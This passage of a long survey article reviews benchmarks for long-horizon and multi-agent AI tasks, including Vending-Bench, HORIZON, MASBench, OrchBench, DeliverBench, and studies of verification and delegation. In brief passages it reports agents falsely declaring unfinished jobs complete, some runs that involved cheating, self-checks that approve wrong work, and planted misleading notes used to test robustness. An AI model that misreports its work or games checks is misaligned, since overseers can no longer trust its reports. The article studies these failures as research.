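Each letter adds 20 points to the maximum score, so the percentage fell as letters were added even though GLM-4.5 earned about the same number of points. It averaged about 6.9 points with one letter and about 5.6 with two, three, four or five. Its reasoning may have deteriorated over the longer task, but it may also have stopped exploring too soon or been able to find only the easiest rules.

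The grid would be easy to split if each subagent had its own copy and studied one letter, because the effects stay the same after a reset. The work on each letter is sequential, since each result suggests the next experiment. The standard set-up gives one agent one game, so it tests only whether that agent can carry on through all five investigations.

Vending-Bench 2 is harder to divide. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers online, negotiates and orders by email, and moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance after a year, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the record among Western models has risen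 by about $822 a month.

Each order depends on what has sold and how much money is left, so most of the year's work has to be done in sequence. An agent can email ten suppliers on the same day, but the inbox refreshes only at night, so extra agents would not bring the replies any sooner. Andon Labs also found that the best models were good at getting low prices, so a high balance reflects more than staying on course for a year.

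### How long runs fail

The original *Vending-Bench* by Backlund and Petersson (2025) included a subagent that restocked the machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business ended after about 18 simulated days because the model acted as though an order had arrived when it had not. Its instructions to the subagent failed, and it searched for a support team that did not exist, then emailed to announce that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it sent another email to complain about unauthorised charges.

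Agents also stop too early. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra first declared a job finished after a median of 7 minutes. On jobs it never solved, it declared them finished an average of 24 times each. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues used a language model to classify 526 failed runs on ten of the projects. The submitted work was wrong in 42% of them, and the agent ran out of time in another 31%. The rest involved cheating, stopping early or inadequate testing. In almost every failed run, the agent's own checks had gaps, even where these were not the main cause.

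These categories mostly describe how a run ended. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to classify the causes. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and used seven categories of failure:

- Environment: the agent misses an error or a change in its surroundings.
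- Instruction: the instructions are unclear, or the agent misreads them.
- Planning error: it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- History error accumulation: it builds on an earlier mistake or keeps repeating it.
- False assumption: it takes something for granted without checking.
- Catastrophic forgetting: it ignores an instruction that is still in its context.
- Memory limitation: the information it needs has dropped out of its context.

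A language model read each failed run and picked the main cause. On 40 runs, it agreed closely with one human annotator, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human annotators agreed less well with each other, at 0.61. The categories are usable, but their boundaries are evidently blurry.

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure. The last three categories in the list together made up only 27.5% of failures. Delegation gives a subagent a fresh context, which helps most directly with forgetting and memory limits, but the orchestrator still has to plan, and a bad plan can send many subagents in the wrong direction. The models date from 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

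HORIZON comes close to testing whether chains of steps are harder than bundles of separate jobs. Wang and colleagues lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by adding required steps, and the website and robot tasks by combining independent jobs. As tasks grew longer, success collapsed soonest on the website tasks and fell most steeply on the robot tasks, where using one subagent per job might have helped. But the tasks in each area were lengthened in only one way, so the difference may come from the areas themselves. Lengthening the same tasks in both ways would separate the two explanations.

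### Two proofs by dozens of agents

Teams of agents have already completed real projects larger than anything in these suites. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math, a company that uses AI for mathematics, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of agents directed by the company's staff translated it into a form that a computer can check and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

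In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

Formal proof suits this kind of teamwork because a lemma, an intermediate result, has an exact statement. Languages such as Lean let an author state a lemma and prove it later, so one agent can use the lemma while another is still proving it. In the library migration, by contrast, an agent that ports a module before the survey is finished has to guess what the new calls will be. Lemmas also vary greatly in difficulty, so a team has to decide where to spend most of its effort. When the agents combine their proofs, a computer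 can check the whole result, however long it is.

The computer cannot check whether the agents have stated the intended theorem, so a benchmark would have to fix the main statement and its definitions in advance. Published proofs are also already divided into lemmas and chapters, so an agent could do well by following that outline and handing out the parts. A benchmark could give some agents the outline and others only the final theorem, and compare how far they get. Without knowing how long one agent would need, we also cannot tell from the 11 and 24 days how much these projects gained from dividing the work.

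## Parallel structure: dependency graphs and the critical path

How much time a team can save by dividing a job depends on which parts have to wait for others. A *dependency graph* shows these waits, with a node for each subtask and an arrow from each subtask to any other that needs its result. In the library migration, arrows run from the survey to each of the eight ports, from each port to integration debugging, and from debugging to the final check.

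Suppose the survey takes 10 minutes, each port 30, the debugging 40 and the final check 10. An agent working alone needs the sum of these times, which is the work, measured here in minutes instead of commands:

*W* = 10 + 8 × 30 + 40 + 10 = 300 minutes

A team can do the ports side by side, but it still has to get through the critical path, which consists of the survey, one port, the debugging and the final check:

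*C* = 10 + 30 + 40 + 10 = 90 minutes

The largest possible speed-up is *W*/*C*, or about 3.3, no matter how many agents join. A smaller team has to do the ports in several rounds, which lengthens the *makespan* (the time from the start of the job to the end of its last subtask).

| Agents | Rounds of ports | Makespan (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 300 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 180 | 1.7 |
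| 3 | 3 | 150 | 2.0 |
| 4 to 7 | 2 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 8 or more | 1 | 90 | 3.3 |

Adding a fifth, sixth or seventh agent saves no time, because even seven agents need a second round for the last port. Reaching the limit takes eight agents, and seven of them are idle during the 60 minutes of surveying, debugging and checking.

If one module is harder than the rest and its port takes 50 minutes, the critical path grows to 110 minutes. Porting the other seven modules faster would then save money but no time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point generally: steps off the critical path do not affect the finishing time, but every step adds to the cost.

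A benchmark should compare the makespan with the critical path, because a speed-up of 2.5 is good for a job that allows at most 3.3 but poor for one that allows 20. With no cap on how many subtasks could run at once, *SPOQ* (2026), a system for scheduling coding agents, came within about 11% of the critical path on graphs of 50 and 100 subtasks, with speed-ups of 6.3 and 9.3. On a server with only two slots, it took 2.7 to 12.9 times as long as the critical path. The shortage of slots explains this gap, since even a perfect scheduler would need ten rounds, or ten times the critical path, to run twenty equal, independent subtasks on two slots.

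The number of subagents running at once, one of the measures in *SwarmBench* (2026), is a weaker guide because agents can be busy with work that isn't needed. Moonshot AI ran into this problem when it trained Kimi K2.5 to manage up to 100 subagents. The company used a "critical steps" measure to distinguish real parallel progress from unnecessary work, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

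### What coordination adds

The figures for the migration assume that handing over a port takes no time and that the finished ports fit together. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, name two costs that a lone agent avoids. Subagents spend time rediscovering what the orchestrator already knows (re-exploration), and someone has to reconcile their results (alignment). For a group of subtasks that are ready at the same time, the comparison is:

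time in sequence = sum of all the subtasks

time in parallel = longest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

With eight agents, the ports take 30 minutes instead of 240, so dividing them saves time as long as the two kinds of overhead total less than 210 minutes. For two subtasks of 10 minutes each, the overhead must total less than 10 minutes.

SquidAgent estimates these overheads and runs a group in parallel only if it predicts a speedup of at least 1.9 times. When Lin and colleagues made it run every eligible group in parallel, its output speed on four writing and analysis tasks fell by 32%, from 42.9 to 29.1 words per second. Words per second is a crude measure because it rewards long answers. Lin and colleagues also chose the 1.9 threshold using one of the four tasks, but output speed fell on the other three as well.

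An orchestrator also has trouble predicting how long subtasks will take. Lin and colleagues had a model estimate the output length and running time of 59 subtasks. The rank correlation between the estimates and the actual values was 0.77 for length but only 0.16 for time. An orchestrator that worked out the critical path from its own time estimates would often pick the wrong chain.

The way a team divides the job matters too. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had agents write 28 Python projects. On the smaller projects, a team with one agent per file took 806 seconds on average, against 800 for a single agent, and cost 44% more. Yang and colleagues blame files with conflicting interfaces, which the agents had to rewrite. On the larger projects, the same kind of team was 1.56 times as fast as a single agent and cost 60% more.

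Their own system keeps closely connected files with one agent and starts each file as soon as the files it depends on are finished. It was 1.8 times as fast as the single agent on the smaller projects and 2.1 times as fast on the larger ones. It also cost about a third less and passed more tests. The finest split is therefore not always the fastest, and a benchmark that rewards agents for starting many subagents would reward the wrong plan here.

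Larger jobs leave more room to make up for this overhead. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, gave agents programs with 4 to 32 modules and five bugs in each module. With 4 modules, a team of agents took about one and a half times as long as a single agent. With 32, the team was 3.7 times as fast, for about twice the input cost. These are modelled times, calculated by adding up the slowest agent's time in each round. A slow test suite could remove most of the gain, since the speed-up would fall to 2.4 times if each stage of checking took one minute and to 1.3 times if it took five.

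A graph that records only the order of subtasks can also miss conflicts between them. In one of the paper's examples, a shop must apply a discount once, in either the pricing module or the checkout module. Two agents fix one module each, and each fix works on its own, but together they apply the discount twice. Such conflicts arose in 11 of 28 runs on a set of small repair tasks. Merging all the edits solved none of the 11. Testing the edits separately and combining only compatible ones solved all 11, as did having a single agent work on the whole program.

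### MASBench: which task shapes suit a team

In these experiments, several features of a job change at once. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MASBench, that varies them separately. It consists mostly of arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle describes the canned goods in several supermarkets, with each quantity defined in terms of others, and the solver must work out how many products one shop has. A program generates each puzzle from a dependency graph, which it can make longer or wider. The benchmark has five such settings, or axes, with values from 2 to 12, and about 3,600 test problems.

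| Axis | What a higher value means | Team of weaker subagents | Team of stronger subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | a longer chain of steps leading to the answer | no gain over one agent | no gain |
| Horizon | more intermediate answers to carry into later problems | gain | no gain |
| Breadth | more inputs feeding into a single step | gain | no gain |
| Parallel | more independent problems | gain | no gain |
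| Robustness | more subtasks with a planted false answer | gain | gain |

The orchestrator was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which Ke and colleagues trained with a reward for correct answers. It read the puzzle and wrote out the whole team at once, including each subagent's instructions and which subagents would pass results to which others. It saw no results along the way, so it could not change the plan. The subagents were either the same small model or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. Ke and colleagues compared each team with one subagent of the same kind working alone.

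Ke and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain on Depth to the strict order of the steps. One agent can follow a chain in a single line of reasoning, and splitting it up only adds handovers. The stronger subagents could already handle the other structures alone, so coordination errors and overhead cancelled out any benefit. Ke and colleagues conclude that a team helps most when the task is near the limit of what one subagent can do.

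That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The orchestrator was trained on thousands of MASBench problems and the single agent was not, so some of the gain may come from training. In the runs with stronger subagents, a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator still planned the work of a 120-billion-parameter model, and a bad plan could have limited the results. Replacing the orchestrator with a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model made the results worse. That model tended to solve the puzzle itself and then pass the whole puzzle to one subagent.

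Training matters most for the Robustness result. Each of these problems contains a planted note that tells the agent to verify the information before accepting it, then gives a wrong answer. The lone agent usually accepted the wrong answer and scored close to zero. Ke and colleagues say teams are "inherently more resilient" because their members can check one another. But the team also scored close to zero when the orchestrator was trained without the planted notes. A team structure alone was evidently not enough, and a lone agent with the same training might also have learned to ignore the notes.

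The orchestrator did learn to match its teams to the structure of the tasks. For independent problems, it started about as many parallel subagents as there were problems. For long chains, it usually settled on a short sequence of parsing the puzzle, solving it, verifying the result and giving the answer. This matching did not necessarily make the answers more accurate. The orchestrator also had little to discover, because the puzzle text on the Parallel axis includes a statement that each problem is independent and "can be solved in parallel".

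MASBench measures accuracy but not finishing time. A wide dependency graph should help a team mainly by letting it finish sooner, so stronger subagents may have saved time by running in parallel even though they showed no gain in accuracy on the Parallel axis.

### OrchBench: planning on a fixed graph

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) scores time without running any subagents. The model only writes a plan, and a simulator calculates how that plan would turn out. The benchmark works this way because, when a real team fails, it is often hard to tell whether the plan or the work was at fault.

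The model receives a finished dependency graph with 10 to 1,000 subtasks. A language model expanded the graph from real questions about finance, data science, research papers and databases. Each subtask comes with a running time, a size in tokens and a label for how much shortening degrades its result. The model may use up to 100 agents, each with a limited context window. It decides which agent does each subtask, which results agents pass to one another, and how much of each result to keep.

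To control the shape of the graphs, Ren and colleagues define *natural parallelism* as *k*₉₉/*n*. Here *n* is the number of subtasks, and *k*₉₉ is the smallest number of agents that achieves 99% of the possible time saving:

*k*₉₉ = smallest *k* for which *M*ₖ ≤ *C* + 0.01 × (*W* − *C*)

*M*ₖ is the makespan with *k* agents. In the migration, *W* − *C* is 210 minutes, so the makespan must be at most 92.1 minutes. Seven agents take 120 minutes and eight take 90, so *k*₉₉ is 8. With 11 subtasks, the natural parallelism is 8/11, or about 0.73. Natural parallelism indicates how large a useful team could be, rather than how much time the team could save, which is given by *W*/*C*.

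The simulator starts a subtask when all the results it needs are ready and its agent is free. An agent can reuse its own earlier results without using extra tokens or time. If a result comes from another agent, the plan has to include a transfer, which uses both. Shortening a result saves space but lowers its quality. Keeping 60% of a result preserves about 84% of the quality for the least sensitive kind of result and 53% for the most sensitive. If the plan leaves out a necessary transfer, the simulator halves the quality of that input. Quality losses carry over to every later subtask that depends on the affected result.

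The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (*Q* + *C*/*M* + *T*₁/*T*) / 3

*Q* is the average quality of the final results, *M* is the plan's makespan, *T* is the number of tokens it uses, and *T*₁ is the number a single agent would use. The last two terms cannot exceed 1. If handovers took no time, four agents on the migration would score 90/120, or 0.75, for speed, and a single agent would score 0.30. But the single agent always gets full marks for tokens, so a team that uses more tokens has to make up the difference through speed or quality.

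Ren and colleagues conclude that passing on the right information matters more than the number of agents. On graphs of 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini both used about 63 agents. Gemini's plans left out an average of 0.07 necessary information transfers and scored 0.69 for quality, while Doubao's left out 22.7 and scored 0.44. At 1,000 subtasks, Gemini still covered all the necessary transfers, but Claude Opus 4.8 covered only 44%, down from 98% at 500.

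The number of agents had almost no correlation with quality on the 100-subtask graphs (−0.02). This is weak evidence that team size has little effect, because the models' average team sizes there ranged only from 58 to 64, and the correlation on 20-subtask graphs was 0.72. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Ren and colleagues raised the maximum team size from 16 to 64. The models used more than twice as many agents, but their scores hardly changed.

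Teams helped most when the context window was small. With 16,000 tokens, a team's quality was 0.30 higher than a single agent's, because the single agent had to keep shortening its notes. With 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.007 and came from the graphs of 100 subtasks, while on smaller graphs the single agent was slightly better.

The plans were also much slower than the critical path, the shortest completion time the graph allows. On graphs of 100 subtasks, their average speed score was 0.34 for the most parallel graphs and 0.51 for the least parallel, where 1 would match the critical path. On more parallel graphs, the models could save more time but had more agents to coordinate.

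### How far to trust the simulated scores

The result about lost information depends heavily on the penalty for missing transfers. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty and rescored the same plans, the quality gap between Gemini and Doubao shrank from 0.247 to 0.011. In a real run, a subagent might notice the missing information and look for it in a shared folder, which would take time but not necessarily reduce quality. Only real runs can show whether a forgotten transfer should halve the quality of an input.

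One experiment with real agents suggests that missing handovers do some harm. For 20 tasks, Ren and colleagues used the simulator to look for one handover that would improve the plan, then ran the plan with and without it. The average score was 3.75 out of 5 without the handover and 4.15 with it. The sample is small and another model did the grading, but the added handover was the only difference between the plans.

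To validate the benchmark as a whole, they compared the simulated scores of six models with the quality of their work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The correlation was 0.816, but with only six models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.98. Leaving out Doubao lowers the correlation to 0.42, and leaving out GLM-5.1 raises it to 0.95. The scores are probably related to real quality, but six models are too few to show how closely.

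The correlation between simulated and real running times was −0.26, so the simulator did not predict which models would finish sooner. Ren and colleagues attribute this to differences between harnesses, and they found almost no correlation between the models' running times in two real harnesses (−0.10). OrchBench's speed score therefore measures how well a model schedules work when it knows every duration in advance. Real orchestrators rarely know the durations, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that they estimate them badly.

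Ren and colleagues had language models review 70 of the graphs, and 24 were rejected by at least one reviewer. Common faults were repeated checking steps and needlessly split subtasks. The generator had to reach a set number of subtasks and a set level of parallelism, so some of the parallelism is probably there only to meet those targets.

Simulation is still useful for screening plans, because it used only 1.3% of the tokens of the real runs and about a tenth of the time. But OrchBench cannot test decomposition, because the model never chooses the subtasks. For the migration, OrchBench would supply all 11 subtasks and the 17 arrows between them, and the model would only have to assign the ports and get the survey's results to every agent that needed them. If a model that did this perfectly had to plan the job from scratch, it could still start porting modules before anyone had read the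 new library's documentation.

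## Tasks that mix retrieval, implementation, verification, debugging and synthesis

In the library migration, the survey is research and the ports are programming, so an orchestrator that delegates both has to write different instructions, provide different tools and judge the results differently. A dependency graph doesn't capture this difference, because it shows only how long each task takes and which tasks must finish first.

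In a *heterogeneous task*, such as the migration, different kinds of work are parts of one job. The orchestrator has to recognise what each part needs, and a mistake in one part carries into the next. Giving every subagent a copy of the orchestrator's own instructions works in the crafting game but would ruin the migration. A suite of different tasks, such as 50 search questions and 50 programming jobs, doesn't test how an agent handles such a job. Its average score covers a range of abilities, but nothing an agent finds in a search question is used in a programming job.

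### Five kinds of work

The survey is a *retrieval* task, and it has to find every changed call because all the ports depend on the list. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests broad retrieval with 200 questions whose answers are large tables. One question asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. People needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per question. The grader matches the agent's rows to the correct ones and checks them cell by cell, but the agent succeeds only if the whole table is right. The best system in the paper, a team of agents using OpenAI's o3, succeeded in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 20% for people working alone. The same system scored 57.3% on individual cells.

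The agents left out correct entries more often than they added wrong ones. Omissions could do more harm in the migration, because a port that uses a wrong replacement will probably fail its tests at once, while a call missing from the list could go unnoticed in several modules until the final check.

*Implementation* means building something to a specification. Tests can usually check it, but they miss some defects. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 changes to open-source programs that each introduced a defect. Developers fixed these defects a median of 88 days later. One change altered how the Python testing tool pytest recognises virtual environments. It passed review, but the package manager conda doesn't create the file that the new code looks for, so pytest began collecting test files from installed packages.

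Agents received the original job and no hint of the defect. On average, eleven models passed the original tests 60.7% of the time, but they both passed the tests and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Roughly three in four solutions that passed the tests therefore still had the defect. This rate should be lower for ordinary code, because Patel and colleagues chose only changes where human developers had already made the mistake. Still, a subagent that ported a module with such a defect would report success, and the defect would surface in someone else's part of the job.

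*Verification* means judging work that already exists. The instructions for a checking agent in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) show why this is hard. The checker should run the actual deliverable and work out the expected answer independently. It should also avoid checks that a wrong answer could pass and avoid repeating the first agent's mistake.

To grade an agent's verdict on its own work, a benchmark has to establish whether the work was correct when the agent checked it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) replayed each run up to its first complete solution in a fresh environment and applied the official grader. The ten agents they studied checked their work in 99.5% of runs, and their error reports were correct 92.7% of the time. But the agents caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those, so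 this process corrected about 30% of wrong first solutions. Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, only 51.5% were correct. That figure would be higher on easier tasks, but an orchestrator should not accept a subagent's "all checks passed" without further evidence.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), every automated checker had trouble judging whether linked data agreed across the components of another agent's deliverable. The migration's final check requires much the same judgment across eight modules.

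*Debugging* starts from a symptom and works back to the cause. OpenRCA (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnosis but not repair. It contains 335 real failures in large computer systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at OpenRCA's release found the cause of about 11% of the failures. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the agent built for OpenRCA often fails to examine all the available files and tends to choose the first anomaly it detects. Some of its debugging failures are therefore retrieval failures, and the final score does not separate the two. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) grades the intermediate reasoning as well as the answer, and identifies 16 common kinds of reasoning failure. SwarmBench reuses both OpenRCA and WideSearch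 to test delegation.

Other benchmarks also require agents to fix the bug. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 past bugs from distributed systems, whose parts run as separate processes, often on several machines. In Active-SWE and SWE-Sweep, agents have to find bugs that nobody has reported. Patel and colleagues report that the best agents fixed 20.0% of the bugs in Active-SWE and 9.5% in SWE-Sweep. A wrong diagnosis can waste the rest of a run. In *CodeTracer* (2026), failed coding runs used a disproportionate share of their budget on set-up and repeated inspection, often after an early wrong decision that later steps did not undo.

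*Synthesis* combines the results of other parts into something a person can use, such as a report with a recommendation. Tests can rarely check it, so benchmarks rely on lists of criteria or on expert readers. It is also the last chance to stop an earlier error. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) consists of data analyses with "no-go" decisions, where the evidence is invalid and the agent should not act on it. Based on an expert audit, the paper estimates that final reports rely on the invalid evidence in 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%). The experts also read the reports from 32 runs in which the agent had handled a no-go decision wrongly. Seventeen reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a ruled-out action. The other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute.

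### How much the mixed suites really mix

Several suites use jobs that should need more than one kind of work. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups its tasks into scenarios, such as building the board game Gomoku and then adding features to it. Requests in Toolathlon, from *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), involve several applications, such as calendars, online shops and databases. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a virtual computer to repeat jobs that professionals have already done. The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) come mostly from freelancers. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt long professional projects with the help of 13 experts.

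| Suite | Size | One unit of work | Main form of grading | Best result on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 32 scenarios, 138 tasks | up to five linked tasks; 1.2M to 4.1M tokens, depending on the model | scripts and language models | average score of 56.5% |
| Toolathlon | 108 tasks | about 20 turns | scripts | 38.6% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks, about 150 public | up to five hours | scripts | 24.0% of public tasks |
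| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | median of 11.5 hours for a person | human evaluators | 2.5% of projects |
| DeliverBench | 11 projects, 150 subtasks | 6 to 21 linked subtasks | language model with experts' criteria | 65.0 points out of 100 |

AgencyBench is less mixed than it looks. Each scenario belongs to one of six categories, such as games, back-end programming or research, so most of the variety is between scenarios, as in a suite of different tasks. The million or more tokens are for a whole scenario, not a single task. The tasks in a scenario build on one another, but the agent receives them one at a time, so it never decides how to divide the job.

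Toolathlon's tasks span applications but don't always mix kinds of work. Copying data from a calendar to a spreadsheet, for example, is one kind of work in two programs. Some tasks do mix them, such as checking a database for anomalies and writing a report according to a manual. But the tasks take about 20 turns, so few give an orchestrator much reason to delegate. MS-Eval, which tests delegation directly, builds on the related Toolathlon-Gym.

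Agents' Last Exam has more of the variety that Gandhi and colleagues wanted. In one example, the agent moves a running cheetah into a video of another race, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours. The suite also shows that builders can be wrong about what a task needs. Graphical software is supposed to be the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, yet agents mostly used scripts and shell commands instead. The tasks they passed this way did not require operating the graphical program, but the ones they failed may have, since Sun and colleagues found that agents often fell back on improvised scripts because they lacked specialist knowledge.

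Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fastest. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues chose a single verdict per project because work could meet detailed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. A single verdict makes sense for measuring automation, but it leaves no way to tell whether the improvement came from better retrieval, implementation or planning.

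### A refinancing in thirteen steps

One DeliverBench project shows how the kinds of work depend on one another. The agent joins a team that is arranging new loans for a digital infrastructure company:

- **Steps 1 to 4:** It examines the company's earnings and cash, its permits and insurance, the condition of its assets, and its taxes. This is mostly retrieval and analysis.
- **Steps 5 to 7:** It combines the findings into a presentation for lenders and a briefing for the investment committee. It then revises the loan terms after a new interest-rate notice and comments from lenders.
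- **Steps 8 and 9:** It puts the terms into a financial model and builds two scenarios from it, which is implementation.
- **Step 10:** It writes the final committee papers, an invitation to lenders and a status note.
- **Step 11:** It answers lenders' questions, which a simulated reviewer bases on the documents the agent actually wrote.
- **Step 12:** It collects market evidence to estimate a range of valuations.
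- **Step 13:** It assembles six files for signing and has to verify that their amounts, assumptions and open conditions agree.

Debugging has no separate step, but the agent has to do it when two figures disagree, by tracing the wrong one to its source. If step 8 leaves an outdated assumption in the model, both scenarios in step 9 will contain it, and it can spread from there to the invitation and the lenders' questions.

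Errors did carry over in this way in other projects. In a financial investigation of a manufacturer, GLM 5.2 received a correction that lowered a payment from 48.4 million to 42.5 million yuan. It recorded the new figure in a change note but left the old one in the table used for the calculations. Agents could also recover from errors. During a fraud investigation, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second step because it had not submitted a required workbook. In the third step, it found the omission, rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 transactions and finished with 84.1 points, the highest score on that project.

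All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on their individual steps. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 79.8 on the steps and 65.0 on the package. Liu and colleagues conclude that skill at single tasks does not guarantee a good final package. The comparison is loose because the two scores use different criteria. Poor agreement between files was not the main weakness, as the systems' average scores ranged from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement and from 38.1 to 65.7 for the quality of the individual final files.

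As a test of delegation, the project has the same limitation as AgencyBench: the agent is given all thirteen steps, in order, within one continuing session. The first four steps look largely independent, so a benchmark builder could release them together. The builder could also give the agent only the final goal and let it work out the steps.

### Testing whether each part is needed

A builder can check a mixed task by changing one part at a time. Removing a tool tests whether the task needs the work that the tool supports. If agents migrate the program just as well without the new library's documentation, they already knew the library or could work out its calls, and the survey was unnecessary. Supplying the correct result of one part measures how much of the score agents lose there. An essential part can bring no gain when supplied if agents would have got it right anyway.

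Suppose an agent gets the survey right 80% of the time, the ports 70% and the debugging 50%, and the migration succeeds only if all three are right. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| Parts supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 |
| Survey | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Debugging | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Survey and debugging | 0.70 |

A correct survey raises the migration's success rate by 7 percentage points by itself, and by 14 when the debugging is also solved. If the agent always failed at debugging, a perfect survey would not raise it at all, even though the migration cannot succeed without one.

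*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) applies the same logic to a modular investment system by replacing one component at a time with an ideal version. A gain identifies a bottleneck. The paper records the lack of a gain as "unresolved", because a later component may not use the better input. Some repairs helped only in combination, so the paper also tests all eight combinations of three repairs. Testing every combination for five kinds of work would take 32 versions of each task.

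WideSearch includes a simple removal test, in which Wong and colleagues gave each candidate question to models without search tools and discarded it if any model produced a complete and correct answer. This filter is weak because the answers are large tables. Even with search, the best system rarely got a whole table right, so a question could pass the filter even if a model knew most of the entries from memory. Reporting the score on individual cells without search would be more informative.

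*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) studies debugging by taking tools away from the agent. Each program contains one planted bug. In one condition, the agent can only read the code and report a line. In another, it also has tools for running and inspecting the program, and its instructions encourage it to use them.

Three studies measured something close to the effect of supplying a part:

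| Study | What the agents received | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 31 hardest bugs | logs, traces and notes on the code | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | a description of the later defect | 14.8% | 91.2% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | another round of feedback on failed criteria | 28.1% | 53.1% |

Yan and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because the same ten models attempted the same bugs in both conditions. Weaker models gained most, with GLM 4.7 rising from 9.7% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.9 percentage points and used 61% fewer tokens. The material excluded the fix, but one note describes how the code for restoring a snapshot handles a particular value, which seems to be a good part of the diagnosis. The gains therefore probably came from help with reasoning as well as retrieval. Accurate material also misled a strong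 model in one case, when the output of a failing test led it to look in the wrong layer of the system.

The jump from 14.8% to 91.2% overstates the value of knowing about the defect. The lower rate counts only runs that also completed the original job, which agents did just 60.7% of the time, so the two rates almost certainly measure different things. Still, agents could evidently fix most of these defects once they knew about them. Asking them to look ahead helped less. It raised Claude Opus 5's rate by 11.3 points but often made agents worse at the original job.

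In AgencyBench, a simulated user tells the agent which criteria it failed and why, which in effect does the verification for it. GPT-5.2's gain after this feedback corresponds to passing 17 of the 32 scenarios instead of 9, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 3. But the agents also got another attempt, which could explain some of the gain. Testing them with the extra attempt but no feedback would separate the two effects.

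*VADE* (2026) takes one long workflow and has a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, redo 81 of its steps, one at a time. Reviewers then judge whether each new output is usable, needs fixes or is unusable. This identifies steps that a cheaper subagent could handle, but it doesn't measure how much a bad step would lower the quality of the final result.

No published study appears to have removed or supplied all five kinds of work, one by one, within the same task. DeliverBench would suit such a study because its experts provided reference versions of the intermediate files. Liu and colleagues withhold these files from the agents so that uncorrected errors carry forward. If they put the correct financial model into the workspace after step 8 and reran the remaining five steps, the change in the final score would measure how much agents lose by building on their own version.

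## Scoring the decision to delegate

An orchestrator can delegate badly and still get the right result. In the library migration, it might start a subagent to rename one variable, or port all eight modules itself when subagents would have saved hours. The finished program could pass every test in both cases. To score the decision to delegate, a benchmark needs a standard for when to delegate.

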